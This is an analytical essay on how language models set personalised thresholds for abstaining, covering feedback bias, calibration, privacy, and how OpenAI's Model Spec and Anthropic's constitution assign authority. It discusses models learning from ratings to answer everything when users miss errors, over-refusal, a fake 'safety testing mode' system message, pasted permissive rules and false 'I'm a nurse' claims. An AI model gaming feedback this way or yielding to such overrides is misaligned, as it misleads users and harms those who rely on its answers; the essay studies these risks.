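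The success on images is limited evidence, because Bhatt and colleagues corrupted the images so that each form of help was good for some animals and bad for others, and only five people used each method. Still, the pattern agrees with their simulations, in which personal policies helped people whose needs varied by subject but not people who did equally well with any form of help.

Modiste also received feedback after every trial on whether the person's decision was right, which is better evidence than most products will ever have. A chatbot that suggests a dose seldom gets data on what the parent gave or how the child fared, so it has to rely on the parent's reactions.

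Ordinary preference training relies on reactions as well. Raters compare two replies, and a reward model learns to score replies as the raters would. Combining everyone's comparisons produces one standard for all users, whereas a personalised version would also give the reward model information about the user. Wen and colleagues describe a related method, SALMON, whose reward model scores replies against principles that people write. People could write the principle "this user would rather have no answer than a doubtful one", but they would still need to know that it was true of the user. Wen and colleagues warn that preference training can make a model abstain too often if the preference data favour abstaining. Data from users who cannot spot errors would make it abstain too rarely.

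### When users miss errors

Suppose the model gives an answer with probability p of being correct. The user rewards every answer that looks right with 1 and penalises every error she notices with L. She notices only a fraction d of errors. An abstention earns 0. The expected reward for answering is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)dL.

The middle term is the reward for errors that she took for correct answers. Collecting terms gives

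1 − (1 − p)d(1 + L).

A system that maximises this reward answers whenever it is above 0, that is, whenever

p > 1 − 1/(d(1 + L)).

If the right-hand side is negative, the learned threshold is 0. When d = 1, it reduces to L/(1 + L), the correct threshold for cost-free abstention. For a penalty of 4, the correct threshold is 0.8, and the learned one falls as the user misses more:

| Share of errors noticed (d) | Learned threshold when L = 4 |
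|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 or less | 0 |

At d = 0.2, the system learns to answer everything. On the 100 invented drafts, it gives 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which are worth 72 − 28 × 4 = −40 to the user, but her feedback adds up to +72. If it answered only the forty drafts at 0.95, its answers would be worth 38 − 2 × 4 = 30 to her, but her feedback would add up to only +38. Anyone who judged the two policies by feedback would therefore choose the one that harms her.

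The bias also reverses which users get a more cautious model. With a penalty of 20 for an uncaught error, a clinician who catches 90% of errors should have a threshold of about 0.74, and a patient who catches 10% should have one of about 0.95. If the system counts each complaint from either user as −20, it learns thresholds of 0.95 for the clinician and 0.52 for the patient, so it is less cautious with the patient, who depends more on the model being right.

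If the developer knows d, they can correct for it by counting each noticed error as −((1 + L)/d − 1). For L = 4 and d = 0.2, that is −24 instead of −4, and the learned threshold returns to 0.8. The developer can estimate d by having experts grade a sample of answers and checking what share of the errors users had flagged. A single d will still mislead if users notice some errors more easily than others. For example, they may report a made-up opening time but never find out about a slightly wrong dose. When d is small, the estimate also depends on very few complaints, each with a large weight.

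When the model abstains, the user doesn't see the answer it withheld. She may be annoyed by the refusal, but she can't report whether that answer was correct. A system that has become too cautious therefore gets no direct evidence of it.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) deals with such partial feedback. In each round the system draws a threshold at random from a set of candidates, uses it to decide whether to answer, and receives feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It then becomes more likely to draw thresholds with a smaller estimated loss. The method aims to keep selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, at a chosen level. Drawing at random lets the system discover that a lower threshold would have been fine. But if a thumbs-down is its only sign of an error, it can control only the errors that users notice. If the target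 is 5% and users notice a fifth of errors, as many as 25% of its answers could be wrong.

Random draws also give some users answers that the system rates as too doubtful for them. That may be acceptable for film recommendations. For children's medicine doses, a developer could instead have a pharmacist grade a sample of the withheld answers. The developer could then estimate how many correct answers the model is withholding, without giving a parent a doubtful one.

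### Liking a reply and being better off with it

The calculation assumed that users fully penalise any error they spot. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found a worse problem for learning thresholds from ratings. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct and some contained a deliberate falsehood. In four of the five groups, two or four of the replies were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5 and also rated the accuracy of the answers.

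Satisfaction was highest for correct answers, then for false ones, and lowest for refusals. Participants had some sense of which answers were false, since they rated them about 0.8 points less accurate on average, but they still preferred them to no answer. Satisfaction differed by about 0.75 points between correct and false answers, and by about 1.9 between answers of either kind and refusals. A system that maximised these ratings would never abstain, even when its answer was certain to be false.

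Nobody in the experiment had to act on an answer, though. A false reply to a quiz-like question does a participant no harm, while a refusal visibly fails to do what she asked. The ratings are therefore good evidence of how people feel about refusals, but weak evidence of how much caution the same people would want when asking about a sick child.

When the system refused twice in 18 replies, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised participants' satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also thought the system's remaining answers were no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Designers of a cautious profile therefore can't count on users to infer that the answers they do get have passed a stricter test.

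Nahar and colleagues also measured need for cognitive closure, a personality trait that combines a wish for definite answers with a dislike of ambiguity. It barely changed how much people preferred answers to refusals, so it may add little to a user profile. People who scored high did rate refusing systems lower overall. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people who scored low. If a developer relaxed the threshold for the users who complain most about refusals, some of those users would be less able than average to catch the resulting errors.

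How much users dislike a refusal depends partly on its style. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) reports two studies, one on requests beyond a model's technical abilities and one on requests that its policies forbid. The studies compared four styles of denial: brief without reasons, factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and least useful, and generally appreciated the diverting one. Better wording may make caution easier to accept, but a pleasant change of subject can leave a parent who asks about a dose of medicine without an answer, just as a curt refusal would. Her approval therefore doesn't show that the lack of an answer does less harm.

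Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and measured both how they felt and how well they did. Most had help from a fictional search engine designed to be wrong on half of the questions. For some participants, half of its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For others, the hedge was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but...".

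| Group | Final answers correct | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No system | 74.2% | n/a |

The first-person hedge made people more accurate but less willing to use the system again. A product team that chose its wording by how willing users were to return would pick the impersonal hedge, whose effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. People without the system did best. That result is less damning than it seems because the system was wrong half the time.

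Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. The gain therefore came from participants being warier in general. When they saw a first-person hedge, they reported searching the internet on 34% of questions, compared with 23% when the same system didn't hedge. A hedge that appeared mainly on wrong answers might help more.

The same experiment can be used to estimate d. Without hedges, participants' final answers matched the system's 80.9% of the time and were right 63.9% of the time. Since the system was right on half of the questions, these figures imply that people rejected about one third of its wrong answers. With first-person hedges, they rejected nearly half. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as noticing the error, a penalty of 4 would give learned thresholds of about 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, both well below 0.8.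 The estimate is crude because the averages come from separate statistical models and some people may have rejected a wrong answer by luck. Participants also spent about two minutes on each question with sources available, so hurried users may notice fewer errors.

A developer who wants to know whether a profile helps should therefore measure what happens after the reply. The developer could assign thresholds at random within a safe range and compare how often customers call back, how often a lawyer's citations exist, or how many test questions with known answers users get right. Ratings would still help the developer choose between two refusals that leave the user equally well off.

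### The privacy cost of a profile

A system can learn that someone accepts doubtful medical answers only by keeping some trace of the medical questions she asked. The thresholds it learns can be revealing even without the questions. A low medical threshold may mean that she has nobody else to ask, and a sudden rise in her legal threshold may mean that she is in a dispute. An insurer or employer could draw conclusions from either.

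A user's thresholds can also identify them. Five yes-or-no replies in each of seven domains allow about 34 billion (2^35) different profiles, more than there are people. Most users would share a profile with many others because people tend to give similar replies, but an unusual combination could still identify someone after the developer had removed their name.

An individual's d would be the most sensitive number to store. A developer who corrected for missed errors user by user would have to keep an estimate of how often each person believes a wrong answer, and a fraudster would pay for a list of people who rarely notice errors. Estimating d for a whole group from graded samples avoids creating such a list but is somewhat less precise.

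The method that starts from a group average needs to store only two numbers for each domain, the sum of a user's readings and how many there are. The developer can delete the conversations behind them, or keep the numbers on the user's own device. If the inference later turns out to be biased, though, nobody can correct it without the deleted conversations. Forgetting everything at the end of each session protects the user's privacy better, but then she starts from the group average every time and may have to answer the same questions again.

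A setting that users choose themselves requires the least data and is the easiest to inspect. But it applies to the whole account, which several people may share. If a novelist and a parent use the same account on a tablet, the novelist's "bold" setting will also apply to the parent's questions.

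## Deciding who may change which refusals

A user can settle for doubtful film trivia because nobody else loses anything if it is wrong. But if a parent asking about a paracetamol dose moves the control to "bold" and the model's answer is too high, her child takes the overdose. She may still be the best person to choose, since she knows the child and has every reason to be careful, but she is accepting the risk on someone else's behalf. When a novelist asks how to poison an adult without arousing suspicion, the person at risk is a stranger who has no say.

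Splitting the error penalty L between the people who bear it shows how far a user's choice should reach. Let L_u be the part that falls on the user and L_o the part that falls on others. If abstaining carries no penalty, the threshold is

t = (L_u + L_o)/(1 + L_u + L_o).

The user can set L_u, her own loss, to any value, including 0. She can't waive L_o, the loss to other people, so the threshold should not fall below L_o/(1 + L_o). This minimum is 0 for trivia and 0.9 for a child's medication dose with L_o = 9, regardless of how much risk the parent would accept.

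Non-answers can hurt other people too. If the child goes untreated whenever the model declines, and that harm is rated 2, the minimum drops to (9 − 2)/(1 + 9), or 0.7. Someone who considers only wrong doses will therefore set the minimum too high. Estimating these harms requires knowing whom a product serves, which the deployer usually knows better than the company that trained the model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let others change

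The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every rule one of five levels of authority, and a higher-level rule overrides a lower-level one when they conflict. The third level is called "developer", OpenAI's word for the deployer.

| Level | Who writes the rules | Who can relax them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody, in any conversation | No help with illicit acts |
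| System | OpenAI | OpenAI | No erotica outside suitable contexts |
| Developer | The deployer, with some defaults from OpenAI | The deployer | A maths tutor gives hints instead of solutions |
| User | The user, with some defaults from OpenAI | The user or deployer, by explicit instruction | No gratuitous insults |
| Guideline | OpenAI | The user or deployer, even by implication | No swearing |

A rule's level determines who can get a direct answer about medicine. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, examines the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec in detail. In that edition, the rule on advice in regulated fields was a developer-level default, so a hospital could switch it off for its nurses, but a nurse using a general chatbot could not.

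Deployers have the most freedom to make a model refuse more. In OpenAI's examples, a recipe app declines to discuss sports news, and a maths tutor keeps giving hints when a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI allows this broadly because it trusts that deployers with overly restrictive rules will lose out to competitors. That seems reasonable for recipe apps, but it is less convincing when a hospital chose the app for its patients, or when users can't see which correct answers the app is withholding.

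Users can loosen fewer rules. If a balding professor asks for insults about his hair, the model will provide them, because the rule against abuse is a user-level default. No message can loosen the root rules, even one from OpenAI, though the company can still rewrite the document that contains them. If a system message announces a "safety testing mode" with no restrictions, the model should still refuse sexual content about minors. This limit on messages is fairly new. Thezvi pointed out that in the February edition, whoever held the top level could change the other rules. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company put the root level above system messages, which had previously had the same authority.

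When a system learns its thresholds from behaviour, it matters whether an instruction is explicit or implied. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults so that they don't drift without anyone asking. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also commits to never letting personalisation override anything above the guideline level. If a system notices that the novelist often clicks "show me anyway" and starts presenting 60% guesses to her as facts, it has changed a default about honesty based only on a hint. Showing her the same guesses marked as uncertain would be easier to defend.

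OpenAI also distinguishes two risks that abstention profiles need to treat separately. The first is execution errors, such as a wrong medication dose, which the model can make less harmful by expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to decide for themselves. The second is instructions that would cause harm if followed, and most of the root rules concern these. A deployer's request for bolder answers about doses is therefore quite different from a request for help with poisoning.

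The new constitution that Anthropic adopted for its Claude models in January 2026 also distinguishes three parties, which it calls principals: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users. Anthropic may add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Claude should put these ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution. The constitution also sets hard constraints. For example, Claude must never provide meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the document's detail and notes that it generally puts Anthropic's own interests ahead of those of operators and users.

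Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. OpenAI also keeps revising the rules. Its August 2026 update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes are relevant to when a model should say "I don't know".

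### Settings for minors

Age is one of the few facts about a user that changes the fixed rules. OpenAI created the system level partly to vary rules by age. Its Under-18 Principles, added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17, are among the hard rules, which neither users nor deployers can override. Under them, the model refuses to take part in self-harm, sexualised or violent immersive roleplay, dangerous activities, substance misuse and efforts to conceal harm. When it detects a credible risk, it should suggest safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. The August 2026 update clarified which relational interactions with teenagers are appropriate.

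To apply these rules, OpenAI has to know who is under 18. When it introduced the principles, OpenAI said it applied content protections through parental controls and to people who gave an age under 18 when they signed up. A teenager who wants fewer restrictions can enter an earlier birth year. Age prediction, which estimates age from how someone uses an account, is harder to evade but can mistake adults for minors.

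Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and a predictor flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It flags 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people who get the teenage settings are adults, and ten minors still get the adult settings. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as does the threshold for answering. If treating a minor as an adult is 20 times as bad as the reverse, the platform should apply the teenage settings whenever the probability that the user is a minor exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Letting adults prove their age reduces the harm of a false flag, but they have to hand over identity documents or something similar.

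Knowing a user's age doesn't settle whether the model should answer the paracetamol question. A sixteen-year-old looking after her brother may ask about his dose at two in the morning. If the model treats every medicine question as one about substance misuse, she gets no help. But she may catch fewer errors than an adult would, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for answering and to tell her to call a parent or a pharmacist.

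### When the same reply helps one person and endangers another

In another of OpenAI's examples, a person writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the model to recognise a possible suicide risk and respond with support. If a camper asked where to buy a rope, the name and address of a hardware shop would be a good reply. That answer would be correct in both cases, so a confidence threshold could not separate them.

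*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS conference paper, measured how much such context matters. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven domains: life, education, relationships, health, social matters, finance and careers. Each scenario combines a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with a profile of the person asking. The profile has up to ten attributes: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic situation, education, physical health, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion.

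Half of the scenarios come from Reddit posts written between 2019 and 2025. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the attributes and kept only the 0.4% of posts that revealed at least seven of the ten. For the other half, they generated about 700 situations, had three people check each one for realism and risk, and wrote matching profiles. GPT-4o then generated questions that a person with each profile would likely ask.

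Six models answered every question twice, once with the profile and once without. GPT-4o then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation, and the safety score was the average of the three. GPT-4o received the full profile even when the answering model had not. Before this, its scores on 350 cases had correlated at 0.92 with those of human annotators.

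Without the profile, the average score was 2.79, and no model scored above 4 in any domain. With it, the average rose to 4.00, which Wu and colleagues report as a 43.2% increase. Part of this increase comes from the scoring method, because one of the three scores measures how well a reply is tailored to facts that only the profile provided. A higher score also doesn't show that anyone came to less harm. But an improvement is plausible, since a model given a user's history of self-harm can avoid an answer that would suit most people but not that user.

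When Wu and colleagues revealed one attribute at a time in 1,000 scenarios, emotion and mental health improved the scores most. They then revealed three attributes at a time in 50 scenarios. Always revealing emotion, mental health and self-harm did moderately well, but worse than revealing the best of all 120 possible combinations for each person. The score for the best combinations is somewhat inflated, because the highest of 120 imperfect scores partly reflects luck.

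A real product would have to get these facts from its users, and few people want to answer ten personal questions before getting help. Wu and colleagues therefore built RAISE, which works in two stages. The first stage runs before any user arrives. For each of a set of sample questions, it searches for the best order in which to ask about the attributes and stores the result. The search simulates many possible orders, explores the promising ones further and scores the replies they lead to. A language model's guesses about which attributes matter guide the search and reduce the computation it needs by about three quarters.

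When a user asks something new, RAISE finds similar stored questions and uses their attribute orders as a guide. After each reply, the model judges whether it has enough information to answer safely. If it doesn't, it withholds the answer and prompts the user for the next attribute.

| Set-up | Average safety score | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 2.86 | 0 |
| Model decides when it knows enough | 3.56 | 2.5 |
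| Full RAISE, with a planned order of questions | 3.77 | 2.7 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the model delay its answer until it knew more. Planning the order of questions added 0.21 on average, but it raised LLaMA-3.1-8B from 3.55 to 4.06 and Deepseek-7B only from 3.06 to 3.07. Wu and colleagues also treat questions about every attribute as equally burdensome, which they note as a limitation. People would probably mind describing their history of self-harm much more than giving their age.

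The profiles in the benchmark are also honest, because nobody in it gains anything by lying. That matters little when a disclosure makes the model more careful, since few people would invent a history of self-harm to get a gentler reply, and the harm would be small if someone did. The results therefore support letting users' disclosures make a model more careful, but are no evidence that disclosures can safely make it less careful.

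### Safety rules supplied with the prompt

A deployer can supply rules as well as facts. In controllable safety alignment, developers train one model to follow safety rules supplied as text when someone uses it. A game studio could then permit violent dialogue while a school forbids it, with the same model. The approach does not specify who may write the rules. If the model obeys any text that looks like a safety rule, a user can paste in a permissive one. OpenAI addresses this by basing a message's authority on its source, and by default it gives no authority to quoted text, web pages or tool outputs.

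### Adding sensitivity and subtracting trust

Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, propose a formula that adjusts for the domain and the user together:

threshold = base + α × domain sensitivity − β × user trust.

Five detectors check each request and draft answer for safety, confidence, the limits of the model's knowledge, suitability to the context, and repetition. The safety detector has a base value of 0.8, which rises by 0.15 to 0.95 for medicine and falls by 0.10 to 0.70 for creative writing. Sharma and colleagues describe 0.95 as stricter and 0.70 as more lenient.

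In the printed rule, the system abstains if any of the first four scores falls below its threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. But the safety score averages three measures, of toxicity, self-harm and attempts to get around the model's rules, so it appears to rise with danger. The confidence score has the same problem, because it adds up perplexity, entropy and variance, and the first two rise as the model becomes less sure.

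The table applies three versions of the rule to prompts with different levels of risk, using the safety thresholds for medicine and fiction.

| Version of the rule | Risk 0.02 | Risk 0.2 | Risk 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed, with the score measuring risk | Abstains in both | Abstains in both | Abstains in medicine, answers in fiction |
| Abstains when risk is above the threshold | Answers in both | Answers in both | Answers in medicine, abstains in fiction |
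| As printed, with the score equal to 1 − risk | Answers in both | Abstains in medicine, answers in fiction | Abstains in both |

The first version blocks harmless requests and lets the most dangerous one through in fiction. The second makes medicine the more lenient domain, contrary to the stated aim. Only the third does what Sharma and colleagues describe. Their code may convert the scores, since they mention normalising them, but the equations don't include that step.

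The results are also hard to reconcile with the rule. The adaptive system had a precision (the share of its abstentions that were warranted) of 0.95 and a recall of 0.98, compared with 0.75 and 0.80 for a version with every threshold fixed at 0.6. It blocked 3 benign requests instead of 15, and its false positive rate in medicine was 2% instead of 15%. But the first four thresholds in medicine range from 0.75 to 0.95 before any deduction for trust. If higher thresholds are stricter, raising them from 0.6 can only make those detectors block more. Deductions for trust or the repetition detector, which works in the opposite direction, might explain the fall in false positives. Sharma and colleagues credit sensitivity to the domain, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the two systems also had different base thresholds.

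Evidence on the trust term is even weaker. Sharma and colleagues simulated each user's trust and ran the tests offline, without live users. Their printed configuration lists the domain adjustments but gives no value for β. If a fully trusted user earned a deduction of 0.15, her safety threshold in medicine would drop from 0.95 to 0.80, cancelling the extra caution for the domain. Someone planning to misuse the system could earn that deduction by asking harmless questions for a month. An honest parent could earn it too, but she would still be no better at spotting a wrong dose.

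Shifting a threshold t by a fixed amount also changes the implied error penalty, t/(1 − t), by a factor that depends on the starting threshold. Moving from 0.70 to 0.85 multiplies the penalty by 2.4, while moving from 0.80 to 0.95 multiplies it by 4.75. Adding 0.15 to 0.90 gives 1.05, which no probability can reach, so the model never answers. A designer who thinks wrong answers are three times as harmful in medicine could instead multiply the penalty by 3 and recalculate the threshold, which would always stay below 1.

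### A minimum that users can raise

A simpler rule lets the deployer set a minimum threshold for each domain. Users can set their own threshold above that minimum but not below it. If the model's developer also sets a minimum, the highest of the three values applies.

A children's clinic might offer parents an assistant that answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold they choose. The clinic sets a minimum threshold of 0.90 for questions about doses, because the child is the one an error would harm, and no minimum for practical questions such as where to park. One parent chooses a bold setting of 0.70 and another a cautious one of 0.95.

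| Request | User's setting | Clinic's minimum | Threshold applied | Draft's probability of being correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, bold parent | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | Gives the dose |
| Dose, cautious parent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | Asks for missing details or refers her to the clinic |
| Parking, bold parent | 0.70 | None | 0.70 | 0.75 | Gives directions |

The clinic needs to word its instruction carefully. If it tells the model to "use a threshold of 0.90", the cautious parent's 0.95 conflicts with an instruction of higher authority. A model that strictly follows OpenAI's order of precedence would then give her an answer she had asked it to withhold. If the clinic writes "at least 0.90", there is no conflict.

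Taking the highest value also keeps the parties' safety margins from adding up. Suppose the developer starts at 0.85, and the developer, the deployer and the user each add 0.05 to be safe. The threshold reaches 1 and the model stops answering. If each party names 0.90 as its minimum, the threshold is 0.90.

The rule protects people only from wrong answers, so a clinic worried about lawsuits could set the minimum at 0.99 and leave parents with almost no answers. The rule should therefore also require the model to tell people where to get help in an emergency, even when it withholds everything else, and no deployer should be allowed to switch this off. OpenAI makes a related commitment that people using its own consumer products should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encourages deployers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it.

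These minimums don't govern refusals on grounds of harm. If the bold parent asks which dose would kill an adult undetected, OpenAI's root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour applies, regardless of her minimum of 0.70 or the clinic's of 0.90. Neither she nor the clinic can waive that rule.

### Claims nobody can check

Suppose the bold parent's draft has a probability of only 0.80, and she replies to the refusal, "I'm a nurse." If she is, she can probably check the figure, and the refusal wastes her time. Respecting her autonomy means taking her word for it, as a librarian would. OpenAI leans this way when it tells models to assume good intentions and to refuse only when the rules require it. Most people who say they are nurses presumably are, and a model that ignores them treats honest professionals as if they might be lying.

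Anyone can type that they are a nurse. Suppose 5% of the people who ask about doses are nurses, and 60% of those nurses mention it, while 1% of everyone else falsely claims to be one. A claim is then true about 76% of the time. Using the earlier effective penalties of 2.9 for a clinician and 18.1 for a patient, the average penalty for someone who makes the claim is about 6.6, and the threshold is 0.87. Once people learn that the claim produces more answers, 10% of everyone else might make it falsely. A claim would then be true only 24% of the time, and the threshold would return to 0.94. These numbers are invented, but any exception that relies on an unchecked claim becomes less useful as more people learn to exploit it.

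False claims are tolerable when users ask about ordinary doses. A parent who lies about being a nurse mostly gets answers that are more likely to be wrong, and the clinic can limit the damage by keeping its minimum threshold for answering. If she asks for help with something that could hurt a stranger, she gains much more from lying and the harm doesn't fall on her, so even one dishonest user in a hundred may be too many.

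OpenAI's rules give more weight to a stated bad intention than to a stated good one, which makes sense because people rarely invent a bad motive. If a person asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model gives the number with a note about safety. If they add that they want to build it and need to know how much explosive to buy, the model refuses to do the same arithmetic. The model should also never ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to refuse, since anyone planning harm would lie. Asking a parent for a child's weight is different because the parent gets a better answer by telling the truth.

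Where a person's profession should give them access to dangerous information or help, the check can take place outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's Daybreak programme added two access tiers in August 2026 for approved security defenders to use in explicitly authorised work. A person without approval can't gain access by claiming in the chat to be a security researcher. A hospital can do something similar on a smaller scale by requiring staff to log in and giving a logged-in nurse a minimum of 0.74, the clinician's threshold from the earlier example. The hospital is then vouching for her and could lose its contract if it does so carelessly.

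Verification has drawbacks. Someone who has nursed a disabled parent for ten years may know more about the parent's medicines than a newly qualified nurse but have no credential. Independent researchers and people in countries without professional registers have the same problem, so verification could make refusal rates less equal between groups. Checking identities also creates records of who asked for what. Verification therefore seems best reserved for requests where a false claim could seriously hurt someone else. For other requests, the model can let a claim shape the form of the reply without lowering the minimum. For example, it could give the self-described nurse the calculation in clinical terms but mark the doubtful figure as missing. A nurse could look the figure up, and anyone else would have no number to act on.

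## Calibrating confidence in each domain and applying the threshold outside the model

A clinic's confidence threshold of 0.90 protects a child only if the model's confidence is well calibrated for questions about doses. Often it isn't, and the size of the error varies between domains. A developer can measure how often draft answers with a given confidence score are right in each domain, adjust the score to match that rate, and have a separate program compare the adjusted score with the threshold.

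The model drafts an answer, and the system gives the draft a score that should tend to be higher for right drafts than for wrong ones. A formula that the developer has fitted on graded questions from the same domain then converts the score into a probability that the draft is correct. If that probability exceeds the user's threshold, the system releases the draft. Otherwise, it sends the non-answer specified in the profile.

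Suppose a draft dose has a probability of 0.80. The logged-in nurse, whose threshold is 0.74, sees it, but the parent, whose threshold is 0.95, doesn't. Changing either threshold requires no retraining, and neither user can persuade the program to make an exception, because it only compares two numbers. However, the system must finish and score the whole draft before showing any of it, which causes a delay. The two numbers also don't show why a draft fell short. If the child's weight was missing, the system has to pass the question back to the model to get a useful reply.

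### Three ways to score a draft

The first score, P(True), comes from showing the model its own draft and asking whether it is correct, with "True" and "False" as the only replies. The system doesn't wait for the reply. It reads the logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes the probability of each possible next word. If z is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False", the score is

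σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The method needs access to the logits, which some companies don't provide for their hosted models.

Stated confidence works with any model because the system only has to ask for a number. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested eleven models on 817 questions about common misconceptions. For each question, the model listed the information it needed, rated its support for each item from 0 to 1, and answered only if the mean rating reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 barely changed coverage, which fell from 94.5% to 93.7%. At 0.90, the models answered 87.6% of the questions and got 89.7% of those right. If the ratings had been calibrated probabilities, accuracy would have been above 90%, because every answer had a mean rating of at least 0.90. Şenol therefore treats the threshold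 as a setting to tune by experiment. Compared with reasoning step by step and always answering, the method still gave the average model about 34 fewer wrong answers and 68 fewer right ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than twice the reward for a right one.

Checking agreement between samples doesn't require the model to rate its own confidence. The system runs the same question through the model several times and checks whether the answers match. Since two answers can agree in different words, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* uses the model itself to rate how similar they are. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, and a model that has learned the wrong dosing rule may give the same wrong dose all ten times.

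### Recalibrating the score

None of these scores is reliable as a probability until someone has checked it against graded answers. Logistic recalibration corrects P(True) with two numbers:

p = σ(αz + β).

The developer chooses the α and β that make the graded results most likely. An α below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and a negative β lowers all of them. The table uses invented values, α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, which would suit an overconfident model.

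| Logit difference z | Raw score | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the raw score lets through every draft with z above 2.2. After recalibration, z has to exceed 5.4.

The formula has only two unknowns, so a few hundred graded examples are usually enough to fit it. But as long as α is positive, the drafts stay in the same order. If a wrong draft has a higher z than a right one, any threshold that releases the right one also releases the wrong one, whatever the values of α and β, and fixing this requires a better score.

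### A learned selector

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured how much a better score helps. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, short factual questions from TriviaQA. At a threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and an abstention earned 0. This is the earlier scoring rule with L = t/(1 − t), multiplied by 1 − t.

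The baseline was a filter that used P(True), recalibrated on 500 graded questions. For the alternative, Terven and colleagues had the model answer 2,000 other questions four times each and graded the answers automatically. They then trained a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, to predict from a question and a draft answer whether the draft was right. They recalibrated the selector on the same 500 questions as the filter. They tested both methods on identical drafts for 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and for 500 questions from another dataset, NQ-Open, which was not used for training or calibration.

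The table averages utility (the mean score per question) and coverage over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Selector results also average three training runs.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA utility | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), raw | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
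| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | n/a | 0 | 0% | n/a | 0 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration alone turned a loss into a small gain. The selector then raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. The 99% interval for the selector's advantage in utility is 0.010 to 0.026, and the advantage appeared in all three training runs.

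The averages combine two different improvements. At a threshold of 0.65, the two methods answered about the same share of questions, but the selector got 16.2% of them wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. At 0.85, which a cautious user might choose, the filter released only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector released 20.9% and got 11.3% of those wrong.

The selector's extra labels don't explain its success. When Terven and colleagues also fitted the filter's formula on the 8,000 graded answers, the filter's utility stayed at 0.024, because refitting couldn't change the order of the drafts. The selector ordered the drafts better, scoring a right one above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 78% for P(True). Terven and colleagues also tried retraining the answering model by reinforcement learning, but the results were inconclusive.

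### When calibration does not transfer

On NQ-Open, the selector did better than the filter but worse than a system that never answers. Its probabilities, calibrated on TriviaQA, were too high for the new questions. At a threshold of 0.85, 66% of the answers it released were right. The difference between the two datasets was sharper on a smaller panel of 200 questions from each. At a threshold of 0.90, the three training runs together released about 62 TriviaQA answers, one of them wrong, and 13 NQ-Open answers, five wrong.

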